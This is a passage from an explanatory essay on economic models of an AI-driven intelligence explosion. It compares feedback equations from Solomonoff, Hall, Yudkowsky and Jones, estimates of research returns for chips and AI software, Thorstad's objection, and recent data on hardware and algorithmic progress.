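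According to Sandberg, the futurist Ray Kurzweil told Moravec and Vinge that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify in theory. Kurzweil preferred a logarithmic factor because, he argued, a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people but becomes only logarithmically more valuable to each of them. His own model also grows faster than exponentially without reaching infinity, because it multiplies the feedback by a stock of computing resources that grows exponentially and independently. Sandberg objects that greater knowledge should make those resources grow faster too, and that any such link would restore the infinity.

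### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

Engineers already use computers to design chips, so faster chips may already be speeding up the hardware trend. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explored this with thought experiments that changed only the engineers' computers. In one, Intel's staff went back to machines from 1998. In another, they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they could use the speed but learn nothing from the design. He guessed that the 2018 computers would shorten the hardware doubling time from 18 months to about 17.

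That guess implies an exponent m of about 1.012. Ten years of 18-month doublings make computers about 100 times faster, which Yudkowsky assumes raises the technology's growth rate by 6%, and the growth rate in the equation is proportional to A^(m−1). With an exponent this small, the equation still reaches infinity, but only after roughly 180 years.

Then he supposed that the engineers are software running on the chips they design. Moore's Law becomes a relation between computer speed and the time that researchers experience. If y is experienced time and speed is e^y, then

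dy/dt = e^y

and y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at time C. Dropping in chips from six doublings ahead now makes progress 64 times as fast. The exponent is 2, as in the model with 30,000 copies, though here the same researchers think faster instead of becoming more numerous.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a numerical example in which computing speed doubles after 18 months, then after another 9, then after another 4.5, and so on, becoming infinite after 36 months. In the differential equation, with the same initial growth rate, speed becomes infinite after 26 months. The equation gives a shorter time because it speeds researchers up continuously, whereas the 36-month version gives them faster chips only at the end of each doubling.

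He called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic", but it is useful for seeing how an obstacle would affect progress. Suppose that in a human world chips would stop improving in 2020 and start again in 2030, after ten years of hard work. Researchers who started at human speed in 2008 and were 256 times faster when they reached the obstacle would do that work in two weeks of calendar time. This holds only if thinking can solve the problem and if robots and sensors speed up as much as the researchers do. If the equipment speeds up less, the modeller has to replace the curve for chips with the slower one for equipment.

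The economist Robin Hanson replied that factors can boost each other's growth in a loop without that growth accelerating, and that the model left out elements found in even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that the loop need not take off. He wrote that the process can stay stuck for a billion years if research output is flat at the point where the feedback starts.

For Hall's 30,000 copies, the most important disagreement is whether a modeller can reasonably hold the hardware trend fixed. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's Law continuing at its usual pace even after one computer had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that superhuman intelligence would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that chips would get harder to improve as fast as the researchers got better. Yudkowsky thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if chips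 suddenly became harder to improve just when AI began doing the work. He also doubted that minds a million times faster than ours would need another 18 months for the next generation of chips, since they would experience the equivalent of the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in 21 hours.

This is a good argument against the exact continuation of the old trend that Hall's calculation requires. It is much weaker support for an exponent of 2, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast may still wait just as long for a factory.

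### Factories, money and the semiconductor industry

By 2013 Hall had taken up Solomonoff's model himself, retelling it as a series of problems of equal size. Solving each problem doubles the number of minds, which halves the time needed for the next, so infinitely many problems fit into a finite time. He then objects that computing is only one of many feedback loops in technology, and that most of the others depend on physical processes. Someone has to build the chip-making equipment, bring in the raw materials and ship the finished machines. Any one of these steps would hold back progress if everything else sped up.

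He also objects that each round of improvement requires the same spending on machinery while the rounds keep getting shorter, so annual spending goes to infinity along with intelligence. Once the length of a round has halved ten times, annual spending is 1,024 times the original rate.

The second objection applies more to Hall's retelling than to the original. Solomonoff fixed the spending at $10 million a year, which adds up to only $110 million by the time of the blow-up, and the growth is still singular. The yearly rent for the 30,000 copies also never has to rise. The physical objection is much harder to answer, because in both models a fixed sum has to buy unlimited computing. Factories would have to produce radically better chips every two weeks, then every two days.

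Yudkowsky also came to think that chip factories were too slow to matter much. He expected an AI trying to improve quickly to rewrite its algorithms and spread onto existing computers before waiting for new chips. He was less sure whether physical work would limit research in general. Particle physicists and astronomers use every available minute on their instruments, so thinking faster would help them little. But most laboratories shut down overnight so that people can sleep, which suggests that researchers are the bottleneck in most fields.

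For evidence, Hall turned to the American semiconductor industry, where engineers had long used better chips to design better chips. From the early 1990s to 2007 he found its finances remarkably steady:

- output worth about $75 billion a year
- $15 billion a year spent on raw materials
- $8.25 billion on capital equipment and $12.75 billion on research and development, together 28% of output

The number of production workers stayed near 85,000, while the number of other staff fell from 93,000 in 1997 to 62,000 in 2007. Yet performance per dollar improved faster than exponentially. On Hall's fitted curve, computation became 152,000 times cheaper between 1985 and about 2011, and the continuous growth rate rose from 0.42 to 0.50.

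If better computers caused that whole rise, the implied exponent is about 1.016, close to the 1.012 implied by Yudkowsky's guess about Intel. Feedback through better tools appears to be real but very weak. The true exponent may be even lower, because Hall counts only American workers and dollars, while the prices reflect progress everywhere. He notes that the industry was expanding considerably in Asia over the same years, so some of the acceleration could come from engineers he did not count.

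The industry, which Hall considered an excellent stand-in for an AI takeoff, is a good one for AI as a design tool but provides little evidence about AI as a workforce. The number of American engineers did not grow when chips became cheaper, whereas the number of AI copies would.

Hall's revised forecast has growth of the whole economy rising from roughly 5% a year to between 70% and 100%, rather than to infinity. The shift would take about a decade, probably in the 2030s or 2040s. Besides AI, it would require manufacturing equipment to start improving and multiplying at a Moore's Law pace. At 5% growth, a unit of capital takes about 15 years to produce its equivalent. Hall thought machinery with parts as small as a transistor could do this thousands of times faster, and that AI inventors would then find uses for the capacity.

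Hall also revived John von Neumann's idea of a complexity barrier, a critical size below which a system degenerates and above which it can keep improving itself. He argues that small isolated societies such as aboriginal Tasmania lost technologies even though their members were as intelligent as anyone else. He guessed that the barrier for AI is closer to the size of the computer science community than to that of a single human mind, or is even larger than that community. The equations above don't include such a barrier.

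All of these models share a more basic assumption, that a fixed group of researchers can sustain exponential progress forever. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express it as an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when the technology improves by 1%. The sum of these elasticities over all feedback loops corresponds to the exponent m. In Solomonoff's second equation, the sum is exactly 1 before AI contributes, so any extra feedback turns exponential growth into an explosion. In the real semiconductor industry it is well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Feedback from AI would have to raise the sum to 1 before any further feedback could cause an explosion.

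Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research today would sustain its own acceleration only if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since coding agents arrived is 9%, and rising.

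## Allowing for ideas that get harder to find

A modeller who stops assuming that a fixed group of researchers can sustain exponential progress has to decide how fast output per researcher falls. Economists have measured that fall in several industries, including computer chips.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Economists call Hall's constant p "research productivity", and many of their growth models assume it never changes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption on computer chips, crops, medicine and thousands of companies.

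For chips, they measured progress by the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1971, a continuous growth rate of 0.35 per year. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers worldwide, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Less talented recruits count for less because they earn less, and spending on laboratory equipment counts as if it had paid for people.

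By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. Each researcher's contribution therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving roughly every ten years. If it had stayed constant, the 18-fold increase in effort would have made transistor counts double every 40 days by 2014. Bloom and colleagues (2020) also report an increase of more than 18-fold in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

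The factor depends on which research is counted. It drops to 8 if each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and rises to 347 if Intel is the only company included. The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry because Intel was a young firm with 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Omitting early research by companies that later declined would be a more serious problem because it would exaggerate the increase, so Bloom and colleagues included Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

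Research productivity also fell in most of the other cases. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. But one of two measures for cotton shows a rise, and the productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones, one of the four authors of that study, had published a growth model in 1995 that allows for such declines:

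dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ again describes crowding, while the difficulty exponent β is new. Dividing both sides by A shows what it does:

growth rate of A = δL^λ A^(−β)

Each time A doubles, the growth rate a fixed workforce can sustain falls by a factor of 2^β. Hall's rule is the special case where λ = 1, β = 0 and δ is his constant p.

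For chips, β is about 0.2 if λ is 1, so each doubling of the transistor count makes researchers 13% less productive. Over the 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, their productivity falls about 20-fold, close to the measured factor of 18.

With a fixed workforce, A^β rises in a straight line:

A(t) = (A₀^β + βδL^λt)^(1/β)

Under this formula, if the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, chips in 2014 would have held about 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of the actual figure of about 3 million times as many. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight.

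Steady exponential growth is still possible if the workforce grows fast enough. The growth rate stays constant when L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which requires

λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A)

Economists call the model semi-endogenous because researchers inside the model produce the ideas, but lasting growth depends on a growing supply of researchers, which is set outside the model. AI could make that supply depend on the technology itself.

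### The threshold for explosive growth

Suppose AI does all the research. If C is the amount of computing (or the budget for it) and A is the number of AI workers that each unit supports, then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation with m = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ > β, exponential when λ = β, and slower than exponential when λ < β.

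Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress 2^β times as hard. If λ is larger than β, the extra workers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and the next doubling comes sooner. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the sum of elasticities is 1 − β without AI labour and 1 + λ − β with it. For chips, with λ at 1, AI labour raises the sum from 0.8 to 1.8.

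Modellers usually express the comparison as the returns ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains r as the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 3, doubling cumulative effort makes the technology 8 times as good.

Papers differ in what they call r. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the returns ratio, λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, so a reader who confuses them will still correctly predict whether growth explodes and may not notice the mistake. But their values can be quite different. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the returns ratio is 5 and the whole exponent is 1.8. A reader who took 1.8 for the returns ratio and assumed λ = 1 would calculate a blow-up time 1.8 times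 too long.

When several technologies increase the same AI workforce, their returns ratios (r) add up. Suppose the number of AI workers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by hardware efficiency. The workforce then grows at the sum of the two technologies' growth rates. On a steady path, each technology grows at its own r times the growth rate of the workforce, so the two ratios must sum to exactly 1. If the sum is higher, growth accelerates, even if neither ratio exceeds 1.

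### Estimating the ratio for chips

On a steady path, the condition for exponential growth can be rearranged to give r without knowing λ or β separately:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and recommend it for rough estimates. For chips it gives an r of 0.35/0.068, or about 5. Uncertainty about whose research to count affects r much less than it affects the raw totals, because r depends on yearly growth rates. The narrow count, which rose 8-fold, gives an r of 7.3, and the 347-fold rise at Intel gives 2.6.

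L = CA holds only if A measures how much useful computation a dollar buys, which a transistor count only approximates. If useful computation per dollar grows at 0.46 a year instead of 0.35, r rises to 6.8, and none of these choices brings r near 1.

Forethought also starts from about 5 and then makes a series of adjustments:

- Human thinking may account for only 60% of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r to 3.
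- Better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies, which might double r to 6.
- The easiest discoveries go first, which brings it down to perhaps 4.
- Experts believe that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, so the final figure should be lower still, though "comfortably above 1".

The second adjustment is the least reliable. Without it, and with the other cuts kept in proportion, the estimate is about 2, which is still above the threshold. Forethought estimates a roughly 65% chance that AI research on chips could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Estimates for AI software are much closer to 1.

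In chips, the difficulty of finding new ideas rose less per doubling than in almost any other case Bloom and colleagues studied. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate β at 3.4, which makes r about 0.3, and most of their crop estimates give an even lower r. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry's research effort grew so fast, so the 18-fold figure is not evidence that the field is especially exhausted.

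### Rerunning the fixed-budget model

The earlier model of 30,000 AI copies, renting computers on a fixed budget, reached infinity after 1.67 years. It assumed no increase in difficulty. Adding both exponents and keeping Hall's starting rate of 0.6 gives

dx/dt = 0.6x^(1+λ−β)

where x is the computation that a dollar buys, starting at 1. If λ is greater than β, the blow-up time is

T = 1/(0.6(λ − β))

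The last column of the table shows how much cheaper 30,000 human researchers would make computation in ten years if their number never changed.

| λ | β | r | Result with AI copies | First doubling | Each later doubling | Ten years of human research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no limit | Infinity after 1.67 years | 10.0 months | 0.50 times as long | 403-fold |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | Infinity after 2.1 years | 10.6 months | 0.57 times as long | 52-fold |
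| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | Infinity after 4.2 years | 12.1 months | 0.76 times as long | 110-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Exponential | 13.9 months | equally long | 7-fold |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | Slows down | 15.1 months | 1.19 times as long | 5.5-fold |

If ideas get harder to find at the rate measured for chips, the blow-up comes only five months later. Growth slows down instead of exploding only if β is above 1, more than five times the chip estimate. Even then, the copies in the bottom row make computation 39 times cheaper in ten years, compared with 5.5 times for a fixed human workforce.

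The second and third rows have the same r, but one takes twice as long as the other because the blow-up time, 1/(0.6λ(1 − 1/r)), also depends on λ. When r is 5 or more, the factor 1 − 1/r is between 0.8 and 1, so most of the uncertainty about timing comes from λ. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, r is still 5, but the blow-up takes 21 years.

Jones's equation also gives the r that Hall implicitly assumed for software. The copies' software improves at 0.6 a year and their number grows at 1.2, which on a steady path implies an r of 0.5. With λ at 1, each doubling of software efficiency would make further progress four times as hard. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to keep its usual pace under superhuman researchers. If AI does the research on a fixed budget, that also implies a specific r, exactly 1 for chips, while the historical estimate is about 5.

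### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion. He disputes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. In a 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions behind this hypothesis implausible. In the version accepted by the journal *Philosophical Studies*, he uses the milder word "undersupported".

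He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, and later ones take longer to catch, whoever is fishing. AI researchers might cope better than people with the volume of existing knowledge, but the fishing-out problem is "a feature of problems, not agents". He argues that even a small loss of productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. His main examples include the 18-fold fall for chips and the fall in approved drugs per billion dollars of medical research, from more than 40 in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s.

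The compounding argument omits the growth of the AI workforce, which also compounds. With the chip values, λ = 1 and β = 0.2, ten doublings make progress 4 times as hard and the AI workforce about 1,000 times as large. Diminishing returns would stop the acceleration only if β exceeded λ, but β is smaller than λ in Thorstad's chip example. His conclusion looks much more likely to hold for drugs and crops, but progress in those fields doesn't create more AI researchers.

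Thorstad's case is stronger against particular defenders of the hypothesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had produced Moore's Law, and inferred that "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, falls in proportion as intelligence rises. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort was nowhere near constant. But with λ at 1, correcting this only lowers the exponent in Bostrom's model from 2 to 1.8.

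Whether recalcitrance has risen or fallen depends on how progress is measured. The average researcher in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971, but achieved only an eighteenth as much percentage growth. Thorstad thinks that gains in intelligence follow something closer to percentage growth than to the number of transistors added. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction, and he doubts that a 33-million-fold increase in transistor counts between 1972 and 2022 made computers 33 million times more intelligent.

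The models in this section avoid that problem by counting workers, who don't need to become smarter. This makes the growth assumption easier to defend but the conclusion weaker. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result an efficiency explosion or labour explosion, and notes that there is still no model of rising intelligence itself. Someone could accept every row of the table above and still agree with Thorstad about machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

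### How long the acceleration has to last

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long the gains can continue. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad answers that one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the relationship holds through a long series of improvements. Sceptics can accept that it held at some point. An estimate of r from 43 years of chip research is better evidence than one comparison with Turing, but it has the same limitation because it covers only technology that the industry has already developed.

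Acceleration can produce enormous gains even if r does not stay above 1 forever. Forethought treats accelerating growth as always one part of an S-curve, in which r eventually drops below 1 as the technology nears its limits. In the fixed-budget model with λ = 1, if β starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with each doubling, the acceleration ends after eight doublings, when β reaches 1. By then computation is 256 times cheaper, and its price is halving every six and a half weeks. After 16 doublings, growth is back at its starting rate, and computation is about 65,000 times cheaper than at the start. Growth stays finite throughout, and the 16 doublings take 5.4 years, compared with 18.5 at the original pace.

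The schedule for β in that example is invented, and a less generous one would give a much smaller result. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "growth spurt", in which acceleration ends early. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that initially use equal amounts of compute, and AI research can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no compute, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Similarly, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. They still think even a temporary period of self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

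The reply shows that an explosion doesn't require endless acceleration, but it doesn't establish how far away the limits are. For chips they may be fairly close. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that many forecasters expected Moore's Law to end within the decade or thought it already had. If improvement stopped after a tenfold fall in the price of computation, 30,000 copies would become 300,000 in less than two years and then stay at that number. That increase would matter a great deal to the AI industry, but it would fall far short of the transformation that Thorstad is arguing against.

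### From slow hiring to a sudden surge

The estimate of 5 comes from an industry whose research effort grew by about 7% a year. The number of AI workers could grow much faster, and there are several reasons to doubt that the ratio would still hold.

One mathematical problem is that growth in output divided by growth in effort equals r only on a steady path, and this ratio can be badly wrong after a surge in hiring. For example, a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 might have staff growing by 7% a year and technology by 35% until staff numbers start doubling every year. Over the next three years, the technology grows at an average continuous rate of 0.56 a year and staff at 0.69, so the ratio gives an r of 0.8, although the true value is still 5. A modeller using only those three years would wrongly predict that AI research would slow down. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the true value is also 5, but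 the same surge gives an estimate of 1.3. Erdil and colleagues show that the method works away from a steady path if λ is large and effort keeps rising, but can mislead if λ is small.

The steady history has the opposite weakness. It gives a good estimate of r but almost no information about λ, because any λ fits the data equally well as long as β is a fifth of it. Separating λ from β requires a record in which effort grew unevenly, and even then noise in real data makes it difficult. Erdil and colleagues report that adding a measure of research effort often fails to explain progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference.

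Crowding may also be worse when a workforce grows quickly. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 as their benchmark, partly because an industry that expands over decades has time to spread people across different problems. They suggest that doubling research within a year could cause far more duplication. If so, λ would fall while β stayed at 0.2. A λ of 0.5 during the surge would cut r from 5 to 2.5 and delay the blow-up in the fixed-budget model from 2.1 years to 5.6. If λ fell below 0.2, the copies' progress would slow down instead of exploding.

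AI could be better or worse than people in this respect. Identical copies may tend to have the same ideas, which would increase duplication. But the copies are all equally able, whereas a company runs out of talented applicants when it hires quickly.

Like Hall's constant, the historical ratio counts the contribution of equipment as part of the researchers' own. A surge of AI workers would bring no extra laboratories, and computing power for experiments may need its own term in the equation. Progress in other sciences also contributed to past growth. Bloom and colleagues point out that this can't explain the fall in research productivity, since outside help would have made chip researchers look more productive. But if part of the past growth came from outside the industry, an r of 5 overstates what chip researchers contributed, and a forecast that uses it would overstate the effect of adding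 more of them.

Finally, research effort would soon grow beyond the range that has been measured. In the fixed-budget model with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the AI workforce grows 18-fold in 1.9 years. The semiconductor industry's research effort took 43 years to grow that much.

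## Measuring today's research effort, hardware growth and software progress

Solomonoff assumed in 1985 that the price of computation halved every four years. Hall used a continuous rate of 0.6 for hardware and the same rate again for software. Modellers can now replace these guesses with measurements, but some are much more precise than others. The growth rate for AI chips has a margin of error of about a quarter, while a reasonable range for software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. Research effort is hard to measure for a different reason. The numbers of researchers and computers have both grown, and a model's result depends on how much weight it gives to each.

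### Chip prices, spending and the total stock

From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by making them smaller. *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how this slowed as transistors shrank to a few atoms across and each further step cost more. AI hardware kept improving, partly through specialised chips and partly through arithmetic with shorter numbers, but transistor counts don't measure these gains. They also leave out spending, although the computing power available to AI has grown mostly because companies bought more chips. A model therefore needs separate figures for computing power per dollar, total spending and accumulated computing power.

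Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by their combined price, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a continuous rate of 0.40. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with one big product change are weak evidence for a trend, but a comparison over nine years gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, is roughly 200 times as powerful as the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, so it offers 37 times the performance per dollar.

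Some of the measured change does not come from better engineering. Nvidia charges a high margin, so it could cut prices without improving its chips, and that would look like technical progress. Epoch AI values the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, so these chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

The same quarterly data add up to total spending of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. In 2024, spending tripled while performance per dollar improved by 23%. In 2025, spending rose by 63% and performance per dollar by 91%, so better chips contributed more than extra spending.

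The total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the stock has passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Since 2024, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the stock's growth and down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

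| Quantity | Multiplies each year by | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, historical trend | 1.41 | 0.35 | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Total stock of AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 7 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 1.61 | 5 months |

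Only the second row belongs in a model with a fixed budget. Cheaper computing explains about a third of the growth in the stock (0.40 out of 1.19), and the rest is extra spending. Dividing 1.19 by the number of chip engineers would credit them with growth that came from investors' spending. Using a rate of 0.40 instead of 0.6 delays the blow-up from 1.67 years to 2.5 years in the earlier model, where 30,000 AI copies rent computers on a fixed budget and ideas don't get harder to find.

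Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold, so each dollar has bought about 43% more compute every year. This is close to the 49% in the last row, which comes from chip sales.

None of these rows measures research compute, because much of the world's AI hardware serves customers or belongs to other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Counting raw operations can also understate how much AI work the hardware does. By one index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

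### How researchers infer software progress

Software efficiency has no natural unit, so researchers measure it by the computing power it saves. If a 2026 model needs a ninth of the training compute to match a 2024 model, software efficiency has tripled each year.

Anson Ho's 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes two ways to get such a figure from past models. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Few models qualify, so one odd pair can ruin the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute, which would be a 240-million-fold improvement as an annual rate.

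The alternative is to fit an equation relating compute, time and performance across many models. Ho and colleagues did this for 230 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. They assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and that the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

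| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 1.10 |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.30 |
| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2.8 to 4.1 |

The highest row comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It draws a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach a given level of capability. That measures how fast models trained with less compute catch up with earlier ones that used more. Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT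 kept 97% of the abilities of the BERT language model with about 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed.

Estimates also differ in whether they include post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Public data on compute for this stage are scarce. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three popular estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because one is about training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

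### Better algorithms, better data or more compute

Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, but he finds this suspicious. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software should be a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and its algorithms don't look different enough for that. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the gain comes from better training data. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but AI companies do spend billions of dollars on data. This matters for a per-researcher constant because some of the people behind the trend write and check training material and aren't counted as AI researchers.

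In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested algorithmic improvements directly by training small language models, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold.

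The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 training runs gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and all other improvements add a factor of about 2.6. The total gain is 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

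A steady yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency need not come from a steady supply of new ideas. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and developers got more out of it every year because they bought more compute. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this can distort a growth rate, using a series of ever larger models of a recent design called mixture of experts. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A developer who had stayed at small scale would have gained perhaps 20-fold from algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law provides.

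This is a serious problem for any model in which AI improves software on fixed hardware, because the part of the trend that came from scaling up would stop. But the evidence has a large gap, since the biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The team also did no experiments on data or post-training. Ho points out that AI capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

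A cautious central estimate is that software improves threefold a year. This is between the 2.1 from the experiments and Ho's best guess of 10, and within the range of 2 to 5 that Ho gets by comparing GPT-3 with a recent OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute.

### Counting people, wages and computers

Eth and Davidson suggest that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research, though the vast majority work far from the most advanced systems. GovAI puts the number of frontier researchers in the thousands. The counts differ by a factor of up to a hundred because they cover different groups. The broader count is more relevant to the trend in published models, which depends partly on ideas from universities, whereas a forecast for one leading developer needs a count of that developer's staff.

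A head count gives a beginner and a leading expert the same weight. Wage bills correct for this to the extent that employers pay people what their work is worth. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues divided all research spending by a typical salary, but in AI most of the "researchers" counted this way would really be computing costs. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that compute makes up the majority of AI companies' expenses, and later estimated that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on it between July and September 2026. At an illustrative $1 million per researcher per year, the method would count that rate of spending as about 40,000 extra researchers, although much of the hardware serves customers.

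These choices matter because the returns ratio r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Take software at threefold a year and suppose that research staff grow by 60% a year:

- counting heads, r = 1.10 / 0.47 = 2.3
- if total research spending, adjusted for wages, triples each year, r = 1.10 / 1.10 = 1.0

The same software record puts AI well above the threshold for explosive growth by one measure and exactly on it by the other.

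### Eth and Davidson's estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the most detailed attempt to estimate r for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether progress would accelerate once AI did all the software research on a fixed amount of hardware.

Eth and Davidson first compared how quickly efficiency has doubled in different fields. In image recognition, it doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Two analyses of machine translation found doubling times of 4 and 6 months, and the figure for Go was 4 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled every 8 months, while the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of 6 months as a compromise, which is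 a fourfold increase a year.

For r itself they relied mainly on earlier estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Game-playing and control systems, amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Programs that test whether logical formulas can be true | 3.5 |
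| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

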